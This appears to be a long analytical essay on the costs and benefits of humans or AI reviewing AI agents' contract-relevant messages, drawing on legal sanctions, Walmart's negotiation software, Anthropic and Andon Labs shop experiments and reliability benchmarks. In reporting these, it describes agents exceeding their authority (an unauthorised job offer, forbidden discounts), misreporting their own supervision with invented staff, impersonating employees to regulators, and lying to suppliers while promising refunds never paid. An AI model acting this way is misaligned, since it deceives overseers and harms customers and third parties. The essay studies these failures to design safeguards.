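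A thorough check would have cost far less than the refund: A$3,200, if it took two days at A$200 an hour. If the reviewer catches 80% of such errors and the refund is the only loss counted, checking saves money on average when more than about 4% of similar reports would otherwise lead to a refund of this size.

### The duty to verify

The American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in 2024. As Vaquill summarises it, the opinion requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI use. The amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may therefore check an internal summary less thoroughly than a court filing, though the opinion sets no numerical standard. Rule 11 makes the lawyer who signs a federal court filing responsible for it, whether the text came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a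 legal research product.

More expensive tools do not remove the duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up real documents before answering. In April 2026 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, warned in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel that the risk remains even when the tool comes from a trusted legal supplier.

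Some courts have since made the duty more specific. Florida's court rules now require filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a general rule on certifying AI use, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned. The Ninth Circuit also told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose where the error came from. When the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026, it said the sanction would probably have been lighter if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

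### Whether checking cancels the time saved

One objection to these rules is that an agent saves little if a lawyer has to check everything it writes. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that when AI does the drafting, checking becomes the main demand on lawyers' time, and clients resist paying by the hour for the draft. Liu and colleagues say that newer models cite more cases per document, including more obscure ones that are harder to verify. Lawyers have already told courts that they didn't have time to check.

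Checking that a cited case exists is much quicker than finding a case to cite. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool that takes a lawyer straight to the cited case. But the tool cannot judge whether the case supports the lawyer's point, so someone still has to read the case carefully.

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, a lookup takes 30 seconds and reading the relevant part of a decision takes 15 minutes. Looking up every case takes 20 minutes and costs $100 at $300 an hour. If an invented case costs the firm $3,000, the median penalty, and lookups catch nearly all invented cases, the lookups save money when more than about 3% of briefs contain one. Reading all 40 decisions takes ten hours and costs $3,000, as much as the penalty, so a firm could justify it only by also counting the risk of suspension, a lost case or lost clients.

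However, a careful lawyer who writes a brief without AI also reads the cases, usually while searching for them, so much of that reading isn't extra work created by using AI. The agent saves the search and some of the drafting. If that comes to 12 hours, the firm still gains 11 hours and 40 minutes over a lawyer who reads every case without AI, after subtracting the 20 minutes of lookups. Checking seems to add far more time when compared with filing the agent's draft unread, but a lawyer who does that saves time by skipping part of the job.

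AI can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked agents to find them. An agent running GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Code, with the newer Opus 4.8, found 63%, and about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. The GPT-5 agent may be the better first filter where missing an error does far more harm than looking into a false alarm. Both agents missed too many errors to replace a lawyer's own check when the error target is near zero.

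Other errors can't be caught by looking up a source. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, which found that even the strongest models sometimes drop good arguments or concede points that the client did not need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Business letters have the same problem. If an agent drafts a notice ending a supply contract under clause 14, a clerk can confirm in a minute that the notice quotes the clause correctly, but a lawyer may need an hour to decide whether the supplier's late deliveries allow the firm to use it.

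## Walmart and Anthropic: letting software bargain

A firm that lets software negotiate can't easily tell a good deal from a mediocre one, because it has no record of the best price the supplier would have accepted. A lawyer, by contrast, can check a citation against the published decision. Walmart started with suppliers it had barely negotiated with before, so even a mediocre deal could be an improvement.

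### Suppliers too small for a human buyer

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, hiring more buyers to bargain with these "tail-end suppliers" would have cost more than it gained. In 2019 Walmart licensed software from Pactum, whose co-founder Martin Rand had studied negotiation at Harvard Business School (Fortune, 2021). The software negotiates by text chat with a person at the supplier. According to DeWitt (2022), the Walmart manager who revived the project, Covid-19 delayed the launch until January 2021, when Walmart Canada began a pilot. That was almost two years before ChatGPT, so the software was probably more scripted than today's agents.

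The pilot lasted three months and covered 89 suppliers. Walmart aimed to reach agreement with 20% of them and managed 64%, according to Packative, a packaging-industry vendor that cites the Harvard Business Review article. Walmart then expanded the programme to more than 2,000 suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa, and 68% agreed to a deal. The negotiations took 11 days on average. They saved Walmart about 3% and gave it an average of 35 more days to pay.

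Suppose a supplier sells Walmart $100,000 of goods a year and agrees to a 3% discount and to wait 35 more days for payment. Walmart saves $3,000 a year and holds about $9,300 more in cash on average, which is worth about $465 a year at 5% interest. If the supplier has to borrow that amount at 10%, the delay costs it $930 a year. DeWitt argues that automated negotiation can improve the terms for both sides, but this supplier would need something in return, such as larger orders.

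About 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. Neither this preference nor the agreement rate measures errors, and Walmart does not appear to have published how often the software agreed to terms it should have refused. The favourable figures also come largely from people with an interest in the project, since DeWitt ran it and Pactum sells the software.

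These results date from 2022 or earlier. A more recent account, *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, classifies Walmart's system as fully autonomous. The system negotiates terms for restocking frequently purchased, low-margin items, and no person approves the deals. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Packative lists both companies as current users of Pactum, but Walmart does not appear to have published newer savings or agreement rates. Walmart evidently trusts the software enough to drop human approval for some goods, but outsiders can't tell how well those deals have turned out.

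### How authority limits cap a loss

Walmart's software can work without approval partly because it has little room to make expensive mistakes. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, customers set rules and thresholds before negotiations begin, and these can vary by region, product category or business unit. The software refers anything outside those limits to the customer's staff. It also checks suppliers' contact details, which should reduce the risk of sending an offer to the wrong person.

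Suppose a purchasing agent may place orders of up to $50,000 and pay up to 5% more than the firm's target price, so it can overpay by at most $2,500 per order. Without the order limit, one extra zero could turn a $50,000 order into a $500,000 order and cost the firm $450,000. Suppose also that reviewing an order costs $4 and catches 80% of errors. If each error costs $450,000, reviewing every order breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 90,000. If each error costs $2,500, it breaks even at 1 in 500. The limits don't make the agent more accurate, but they let the firm tolerate an error rate 180 times higher before reviewing every order is worth the money.

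The limit works only if ordinary software blocks orders that break it. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is much weaker. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that its agents commonly gave discounts after it had explicitly told them not to.

A limit on each deal also does not cap the total loss. Pactum advertises thousands of simultaneous negotiations, and an agent that overpaid by $2,500 in 2,000 of them would cost the firm $5 million. The firm could cap the total too, for example by pausing the agent once it has paid $100,000 above target across all deals, which would take 40 overpayments of $2,500.

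Suppliers may also discover the limit. If an agent accepts any price up to 5% above target, suppliers who deal with it often will learn to charge the full 5% every time. The firm can make the limit harder to discover by keeping it out of the agent's instructions and having a separate program approve or reject each price. A patient supplier could still find it by trial and error, so the firm should set a limit it could afford to pay on every deal.

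### Claudius and the onion contract

A price limit doesn't restrict the other terms in a contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, found this when it let an agent run a small shop. The agent, Claudius, sold snacks, drinks and novelties to employees, who bargained with it on Slack, a workplace messaging service. In the first phase Claudius lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5.

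Claudius could quote prices and delivery dates, but Anthropic gave it no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to check every purchase. That protected the company's money but didn't prevent Claudius from making promises. When an engineer asked it to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, neither Claudius nor its AI manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, objected. Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. If the market price was higher when the engineer bought the onions, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop.

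Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Little money was at stake. If onions had risen to 80 cents, the shop would have owed the engineer $60. Almost any limit on contract value would have allowed the deal, and a check on purchases might not have stopped it before January. A firm could have prevented it by limiting the agent to certain kinds of contract, such as buying and selling goods for immediate delivery.

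Claudius also tried to hire someone, which it had no authority to do. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected, Claudius replied that the manager would have had to approve the job anyway.

That approval would have been a poor safeguard. Anthropic had added Cash to make Claudius more disciplined, and discounts fell by about 80% while the number of free items halved. But Cash refused just over 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash.

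Some of those customers presumably deserved a refund, so not all the approvals were errors. But Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and attributes this to both agents running on the same model. Like the three approvals at Citibank, Cash's approval was not an independent check. A firm that uses one copy of a model to approve another copy's messages will probably catch few of the mistakes that the model makes consistently.

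Forcing Claudius to follow procedures worked better. In the first phase, when customers requested a new product, it often quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. The prices and delivery times it quoted increased but were more realistic. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment from a customer before ordering.

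Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the phase. Anthropic had changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the procedures. Still, looking up a price before quoting it takes little effort and prevents errors that a reviewer would otherwise have to find.

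The shop is a poor guide to how often an agent would make such mistakes at work. Many employees tried to trick Claudius for fun, which ordinary customers rarely do. But a professional fraudster would have had more to gain and might have tried harder. The sums were also small, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

Even in a small shop, one bad promise can cost more than the business earns. Andon Labs, which helped to run Claudius, had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, with total sales of just over $14,000. One of its agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" and priced everything at $1, including $50 store credits. A customer bought 1,000 of the credits, getting $50,000 of credit for $1,000. Andon put the loss at $49,000, three and a half times the machines' total sales.

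The agent also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. When someone asked whether the Happy Hour was affordable, it calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40, and it cancelled orders. Strangers might have been less willing to accept the cancellations, though the law would probably not have helped a buyer who knew that the $1 price was a mistake. A program that rejected any order priced below cost would have stopped both sales without having to interpret the conversation.

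### Andon's shop and café

Andon Labs gave another agent far more freedom in April 2026, when it opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon signed a three-year lease and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a corporate card and the task of making a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. People made the shop's largest commitment, the lease, which came to $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the term.

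Luna had authority over stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Less than two weeks after Andon Market opened, Luna wrote a post for the shop's blog, *On Running a Real Business*, in which it reported approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and deals to sell art on consignment. It wrote that it made most decisions without human input and consulted a "Board" at Andon when it ran into difficulties. It also told Sherwood News that large spending and policy changes needed the board's approval.

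An agent's description of its own supervision is weak evidence, though. One of Andon's earlier vending agents told a staff member that a pricing team reviewed every price change. When asked for names, it listed four people who did not exist.

By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit, according to Stan. Many new shops lose money in their first four months, and Andon does not appear to have published accounts showing how much Luna's decisions contributed to the lack of profit. Some of those decisions were clearly poor, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported overstocking as early as April.

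An agent called Mona manages Andon's café in Stockholm, where a screen on the wall shows how much money is left. Mona started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, in mid-March. Less than three months later it had 18,486 kronor, a loss of 93.8%, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Part of the loss was presumably the normal cost of opening a café. But Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon's account, quoted in Willison (2026). A spending limit would probably have allowed both orders, but any barista could have spotted the mistakes at a glance.

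Some of Mona's messages created risks that had little to do with money. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that it set up an electricity contract, and according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An official who relied on such an email could reasonably hold the employees responsible for statements they never made. A firm can prevent this by allowing its agent to send email only with an address and signature that identify it as an agent.

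Luna's most expensive failure in San Francisco may have been not sending a formal warning to an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to Andon's blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna issued other warnings and arranged training, but took no contractual step until Andon told it to look up its rules. It then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out.

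Reviewing an agent's messages before they are sent cannot catch a message the agent never writes. For example, the agent might lose track of the date by which the firm must cancel a supply contract to stop it renewing, or of the contract's deadline for claiming compensation for a late delivery. An ordinary calendar program that alerts an employee when a notice is due would be a cheap safeguard.

Andon limited the harm to its workers by employing them itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). Unlike an ordinary shopkeeper, it could treat the loss of $26,000 in three months as a useful result, because it had chosen to run the business as an experiment and could afford to lose its stake.

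### 186 deals without a human signature

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment that removed human approval altogether. *Project Deal* (2026), published the following April, describes a marketplace in which agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Anthropic gave each employee a budget of $100, and the agents then bargained on Slack without consulting the employees.

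The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. They rated individual deals near the middle of a seven-point scale whose ends meant unfair to one side or the other. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, evidently because nobody had told it about the first. Another, arranging for two employees to share a day with a dog, wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Both errors were minor, but a purchasing agent that hasn't been told what is in the warehouse could easily repeat the first one with a $50,000 machine.

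Anthropic also tested whether a stronger agent gets better prices. It ran four versions of the market at once, but only one determined who exchanged what. In that version and one other, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per user, Opus against Haiku | about 2 more |
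| Price when Opus sold the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when Opus bought the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Median price of all items | $12.00 |
| Average price of all items | $20.05 |

Some gaps were much larger. Opus got $65 for a broken folding bicycle that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38, and $65 for a lab-grown ruby that Haiku sold for $35. The average advantages were more than a fifth of the median price, or about an eighth of the average price. The average price is probably the better comparison, because a few expensive items could account for much of the average dollar gap. Anthropic adds that the estimates may overstate the effect if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

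Instructions to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for them did not pay less. A firm that wants better prices should therefore probably choose a better model before it rewrites the agent's instructions.

The employees with weaker agents do not seem to have noticed their disadvantage. Employees rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's deals at 4.05. Anthropic then showed them the results of all four markets, without saying which models had represented them, and asked them to rank the outcomes. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That split could easily be due to chance, but a group of 28 is too small to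 rule out a real preference for Opus.

The trial was friendlier than most markets, since the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and Anthropic had given them the money. Anthropic did not design the market to be especially competitive, and it warns that agents working for companies might try to trick one another into revealing information or taking unwanted actions. It also says it does not think firms should let agents trade without human approval. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are no longer current, but two firms whose agents differ in ability would face the same problem with newer models.

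### Bad bargains that nobody reports

Customers complain when a firm overcharges them or denies them a refund, but rarely when it quotes them too low a price. A firm that counts its agent's errors from complaints and disputes will therefore miss most poor bargains, even if they cost more than all the errors it knows about.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 quotes a month for orders averaging $500, and its prices are 3% lower than customers would have accepted. The firm loses $15 an order, or $15,000 a month. If the firm also hears about five wrong quotes that cost it $500 each, it will record only that $2,500 as a loss and may conclude that the agent is working well.

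Reviewing quotes before they are sent is unlikely to help, because a reviewer who sees a quote for $485 cannot know that the customer would have paid $500. If reviewers correct one such price in ten, a $4 check saves $1.50 on average, so the firm loses money by checking even when every quote is too low. A minimum price prevents the worst deals, but an agent can settle at the minimum every time without breaking a rule.

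The firm can find the problem by comparing averages, as Anthropic did. It could assign orders at random to two agents, or to an agent and an employee, and see which gets better prices. If prices for similar orders vary by about 10%, the firm would need around 400 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference. A large retailer could collect that many in a few days. A manufacturer with 20 big negotiations a year would have too few, so it would have to rely on an experienced negotiator's judgment of each one.

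The published Walmart results don't include such a comparison. The chatbot saved Walmart 3% compared with terms that nobody had negotiated, but a stronger agent or a human buyer might have saved 5%. Suppliers liked the chatbot, but that doesn't show whether they got good deals, since the people in Anthropic's experiment were about equally satisfied with good and bad ones.

Judging an agent only on the prices it negotiates can also reward misconduct. In an earlier simulation of a vending business, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage and promised customers refunds it never paid, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Both would have made the agent's results look better. A reviewer who knew what the competitors had quoted could have caught the lie, so a firm that tests its agent on price should also have someone read a random sample of the negotiations,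 as well as the most profitable ones.

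## How often agents err and how often reviewers notice

Most public figures on agents' errors come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, rather than from firms' records of what their agents sent. A benchmark usually measures the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. The break-even calculation instead requires the share of messages with errors that would cause a loss, and the share of those errors that a reviewer would catch.

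### Average success and consistency

Two agents can have the same average success rate but fail at different kinds of task. Suppose a firm has ten equally common kinds of task. Agent A always succeeds at nine and always fails at the tenth, while agent B has a 90% chance of success at every kind. If all errors cost the same, the two agents' errors cost the firm the same amount on average. But the firm can find the kind of task A fails at by testing and give that work to an employee. Testing B doesn't show which work to reassign, because B is equally likely to fail at every kind.

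Researchers measure this difference with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in the test. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability s and its attempts are independent, that chance is s^k. With five attempts, A scores 90% and B scores 0.9^5, or 59%. Some benchmarks instead report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which for B is 99.999%. pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that works, but not to a customer who gets one reply.

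If an agent gets 99% of messages right and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 different messages in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of getting all 100 right, it can get only about one message in 10,000 wrong.

Errors often aren't independent, though, as with the agent that quotes everyone from a wrong price list. If one list in 100 is out of date and the agent writes 100 quotes from each, its average accuracy is still 99%, but 99 batches in 100 are perfect and the other is entirely wrong. The chance of a clean batch is therefore 99% rather than 37%, but the bad batch contains 100 errors, far more than a firm would expect if errors were independent.

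### Customer-service tests

The best-known test of customer-service agents is τ-bench (tau-bench), in which an agent works for a simulated airline or shop and another language model plays the customer. The agent must follow company policy while looking up and changing bookings or orders. It succeeds only if the company's database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

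*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a harder version set in a bank, where the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 internal documents. The best models succeeded on about 25.5% of first attempts, and their results fell sharply over repeated attempts. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which uses the same 97 tasks, reports that the best models reached only about 40% even with the necessary documents included in their instructions. The agents had trouble finding the right documents, but they also misapplied rules they had been given.

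An agent that fails 75% of tasks may get far fewer than 75% of its emails wrong, because each task is a whole conversation and one mistake can fail it. If a task has ten steps that all have to be right, an agent that gets 87% of steps right will complete about 25% of tasks. Some failures are also legally harmless, such as leaving an account unchanged so that the customer has to write again. Stronger models have since replaced the ones that Shi and colleagues tested in early 2026, so those scores are a poor guide to what a firm could buy today.

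The tests themselves contain mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so the benchmark could mark a correct agent wrong. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some tasks still have no valid solution or no single right answer, and that the method of combining scores inflates some models' results. *Lost in Simulation* calls simulated customers unreliable stand-ins for real ones. These flaws bias the scores in different directions, so they are hard to correct for.

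### More accurate, but not much more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 airline tasks that remained after the audit and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general office-assistant work such as looking up facts and reading files. Each model attempted each task five times.

The researchers scored consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The models handled technical faults well, such as a database that timed out. Many did worse when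 the researchers reworded a request, which is worrying for a firm whose customers all phrase things differently.

Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate more closely. But to send only the doubtful messages to a person, a firm also needs the model to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Newer models were generally better at this on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the latest were worse. A firm therefore can't assume that an agent that flags doubtful refunds sensibly will do the same for contract terms.

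The most common rule violation in the airline test was a wrong charge or refund. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Rabanser and colleagues still keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% could still have a good average.

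Tests of this size can't detect the error rates that matter for messages in which errors are expensive. Even if an agent made no errors in 130 attempts (26 tasks, five attempts each) and every attempt were independent, the result would rule out only error rates above about 2.3%. Under the earlier assumptions, the break-even rate for an error that costs $5,000 is 0.1%.

### Damage to documents over repeated edits

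Agents also edit existing documents, such as contract drafts and price lists, where the danger is a change nobody requested. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested for such changes using real documents from 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography. They asked each model to make an edit and then undo it. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and scored how closely the result matched the original.

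| Model | Match after 2 edits | Match after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

These were the best of 19 models, and they lost about 25% of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 was 50%. Four of the models did slightly worse when given tools for handling files and running code, though the researchers used a basic set-up.

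Large losses, which Laban and colleagues define as drops of at least ten points in one round trip, were fairly rare but caused at least 80% of the damage. They also seem to have clustered in particular documents or edits. Claude Opus 4.6 had a large loss in the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 77% of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 50% did.

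Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly left it in place but made it wrong. Altered content is harder for reviewers to catch. Someone who knows a contract may notice that the liability clause is gone, but a liability cap changed from $500,000 to $50,000 looks normal.

GPT 5.4 did better on short documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words), against 59.9% on documents ten times as long. Most business emails are even shorter, and an agent usually writes them once. The test is closer to an agent revising a contract after every round of negotiation. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a stress test that does not measure whether a model completed its task, and adds that working systems can reduce the damage with extra checks.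 One simple check is to have an ordinary program list every difference between the old and new versions, so that a person has to read only the changes.

Partial scores can also make an edit look better than it is. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) grades edits to office files on a 100-point scale and as a strict pass or fail. One of the three systems it compares scored 90 on each of the first four easy tasks but failed all four on the strict grade. The strict grade is the relevant one for a contract.

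None of the studies above counts errors in live, contract-relevant email, so they give little basis for estimating the error rate in any particular firm's messages. They do give good reason to think that error rates differ greatly between tasks and models.

### How many errors people catch

The earlier examples assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors, which is probably too high when they are tired or hurried. Deming thought that people checking paperwork might find only half the errors, and principals at new brokerage firms evidently missed most of the problems in the messages they approved.

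One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to events. When the aid failed to report an event, those students responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

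People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading email is a different task, so these exact percentages may not apply. But a firm that trains its reviewers on drafts full of errors, and measures their catch rate on those drafts, will probably overestimate their catch rate on real ones.

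A more accurate agent makes its reviewer catch a smaller share of errors, but fewer errors get through overall. Suppose the error rate falls from 50% to 1% and the catch rate falls from 93% to 70%, as in the luggage experiment. Out of 1,000 messages, the reviewer then misses three errors instead of 35. Review also loses most of its value, because it stops seven errors instead of 465.

High volume gives a firm another reason to limit what people review. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a live system in Portugal for about 80,000 claims for home energy improvements. Each claim had about 11 documents and a checklist of more than 80 items, for a total of over six million items. GPT-4o read the documents and compared them with what the applicant had entered. If an invoice matched the claimed amount, the system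 marked that item as needing no verification; otherwise, it sent the item to a reviewer.

In a test on 200 samples, 88% of the outputs were accurate, and reviewers could skip about 76% of the checks on individual fields. Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. This suggests decisions got better, but the researchers had no comparison group, and later claims may have been easier.

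Some experienced reviewers estimated that the system saved them up to 40% of their time. Others lost confidence in it after seeing mistakes, even though most were minor or false alerts. Marques and colleagues do not report how many errors the reviewers themselves caught. A reviewer who has stopped trusting the alerts may well dismiss a real one, and one who trusts the system completely will miss any error in an item it has cleared.

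### AI as the reviewer

A second model can review every draft without fatigue. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, measured what such a reviewer misses and how often it raises false alarms. A program wrote 300 credit memos and planted inconsistencies in them, such as a monthly income that changed between sections. Models then checked each memo against six requirements, which gave 1,800 items. Of these, 37% contained a defect, far more than in practice, so Liu also calculated how many flags would be correct if defects were rarer.

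| AI reviewer | Defects caught | False alarms on correct items | Flags that are right if 37% of items have defects | Flags that are right if 2% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% | 16.0% | 69% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% | 4.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% | 1.3% | 97% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last column falls so far because correct items far outnumber defective ones. Among 1,000 items with 20 defects, Haiku catches 16 or 17 of the defects but also wrongly flags about 13 of the 980 correct items (1.3%). Sonnet raised no false alarms on 1,136 correct items, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.26%. At that rate, if only one item in 1,000 had a defect, false alarms could outnumber detected defects.

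False alarms are less of a problem than these percentages suggest, because each one costs only a check. Suppose a firm treats each item as a message, has an employee check only the flagged ones at $4 each, and the employee corrects 80% of the errors among them. Leaving aside the price of running the model, 1,000 messages with 20 errors would cost:

| Policy | Errors cost $50 each | Errors cost $5,000 each |
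|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| A person checks every message | $4,200 | $24,000 |
| A person checks what Haiku flags | about $460 | about $34,100 |
| A person checks what Sonnet flags | about $280 | about $20,600 |

Even Haiku's flags save money when errors cost little. But when each error costs $5,000, a person should still read every message unless the AI reviewer is about as good as Sonnet was here. At that price, the errors Haiku misses cost far more than the checks it saves.

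Liu also ran the same model three times on each item. If Haiku's misses had been independent, accepting a flag from any of the three runs would have caught 99.5% of defects. It caught 92.9%, because the runs tended to miss the same ones, much as Claudius's AI manager shared Claudius's blind spots. When 2% of items had defects, requiring flags from two of the three runs was cheapest if a missed defect cost less than roughly 15 to 55 times as much as a false alarm, depending on the model. Above that, requiring only one flag was cheaper. If each check costs $4, that threshold is $60 to $220 per missed defect, so most contract-relevant messages would justify requiring only one flag.

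Liu tested only for contradictions inside a short document, not for omissions, errors about outside facts or matters of judgment. Sonnet's near-perfect score therefore doesn't show whether it would notice that a quote was missing "subject to availability".

Ordinary software may do better than a language model when a rule can settle the answer. Wang (2026), in *DATUM*, compared the two on 585 map questions using F1, a score that is high only if a checker finds most errors and most of its flags are right. Language models scored between 0.44 and 0.81. A system that used a model to translate the reasoning into precise statements, and fixed rules to check them, scored 0.95 on the 87% of cases it decided. A firm could send undecided cases to a person. Prices, dates and quantities are suited to the same kind of check.

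### Spending a limited review budget

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that when a firm can't check every message, it should consider how serious an error would be and how easy it would be to fix, as well as how likely it is. They multiply the estimated risk of an error by scores for seriousness and ease of correction, then divide by the cost of the check.

The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed time to review 144. Almost all the answers selected by either ranking were wrong. But ranking by risk alone selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the available evidence, while ranking by review value selected about 102. Ranking by review value left 71.6% of errors uncorrected, compared with 88.1% for ranking by risk alone.

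I would not copy that ranking for contracts.

A firm that used this method would leave some of the worst errors unread, because the method favours mistakes that are easy to fix. It left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, and when errors were weighted by seriousness, it let more error through than ranking by risk alone. Park and colleagues give no credit for stopping an answer that nobody can immediately correct, but a reviewer who doubts a warranty promise can hold the email. Their study also used planted errors and no human reviewers.

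Ranking messages by expected savings avoids this problem. A check saves p × d × L on average, where p is the chance of an error, d is the share of errors the reviewer stops, whether or not they are fixed, and L is the loss an error would cause. At an 80% catch rate, checking a message with a 10% chance of a $50 error saves $4 on average. Checking one with a 1% chance of a $5,000 error saves $40, although that message is only one-tenth as likely to be wrong.

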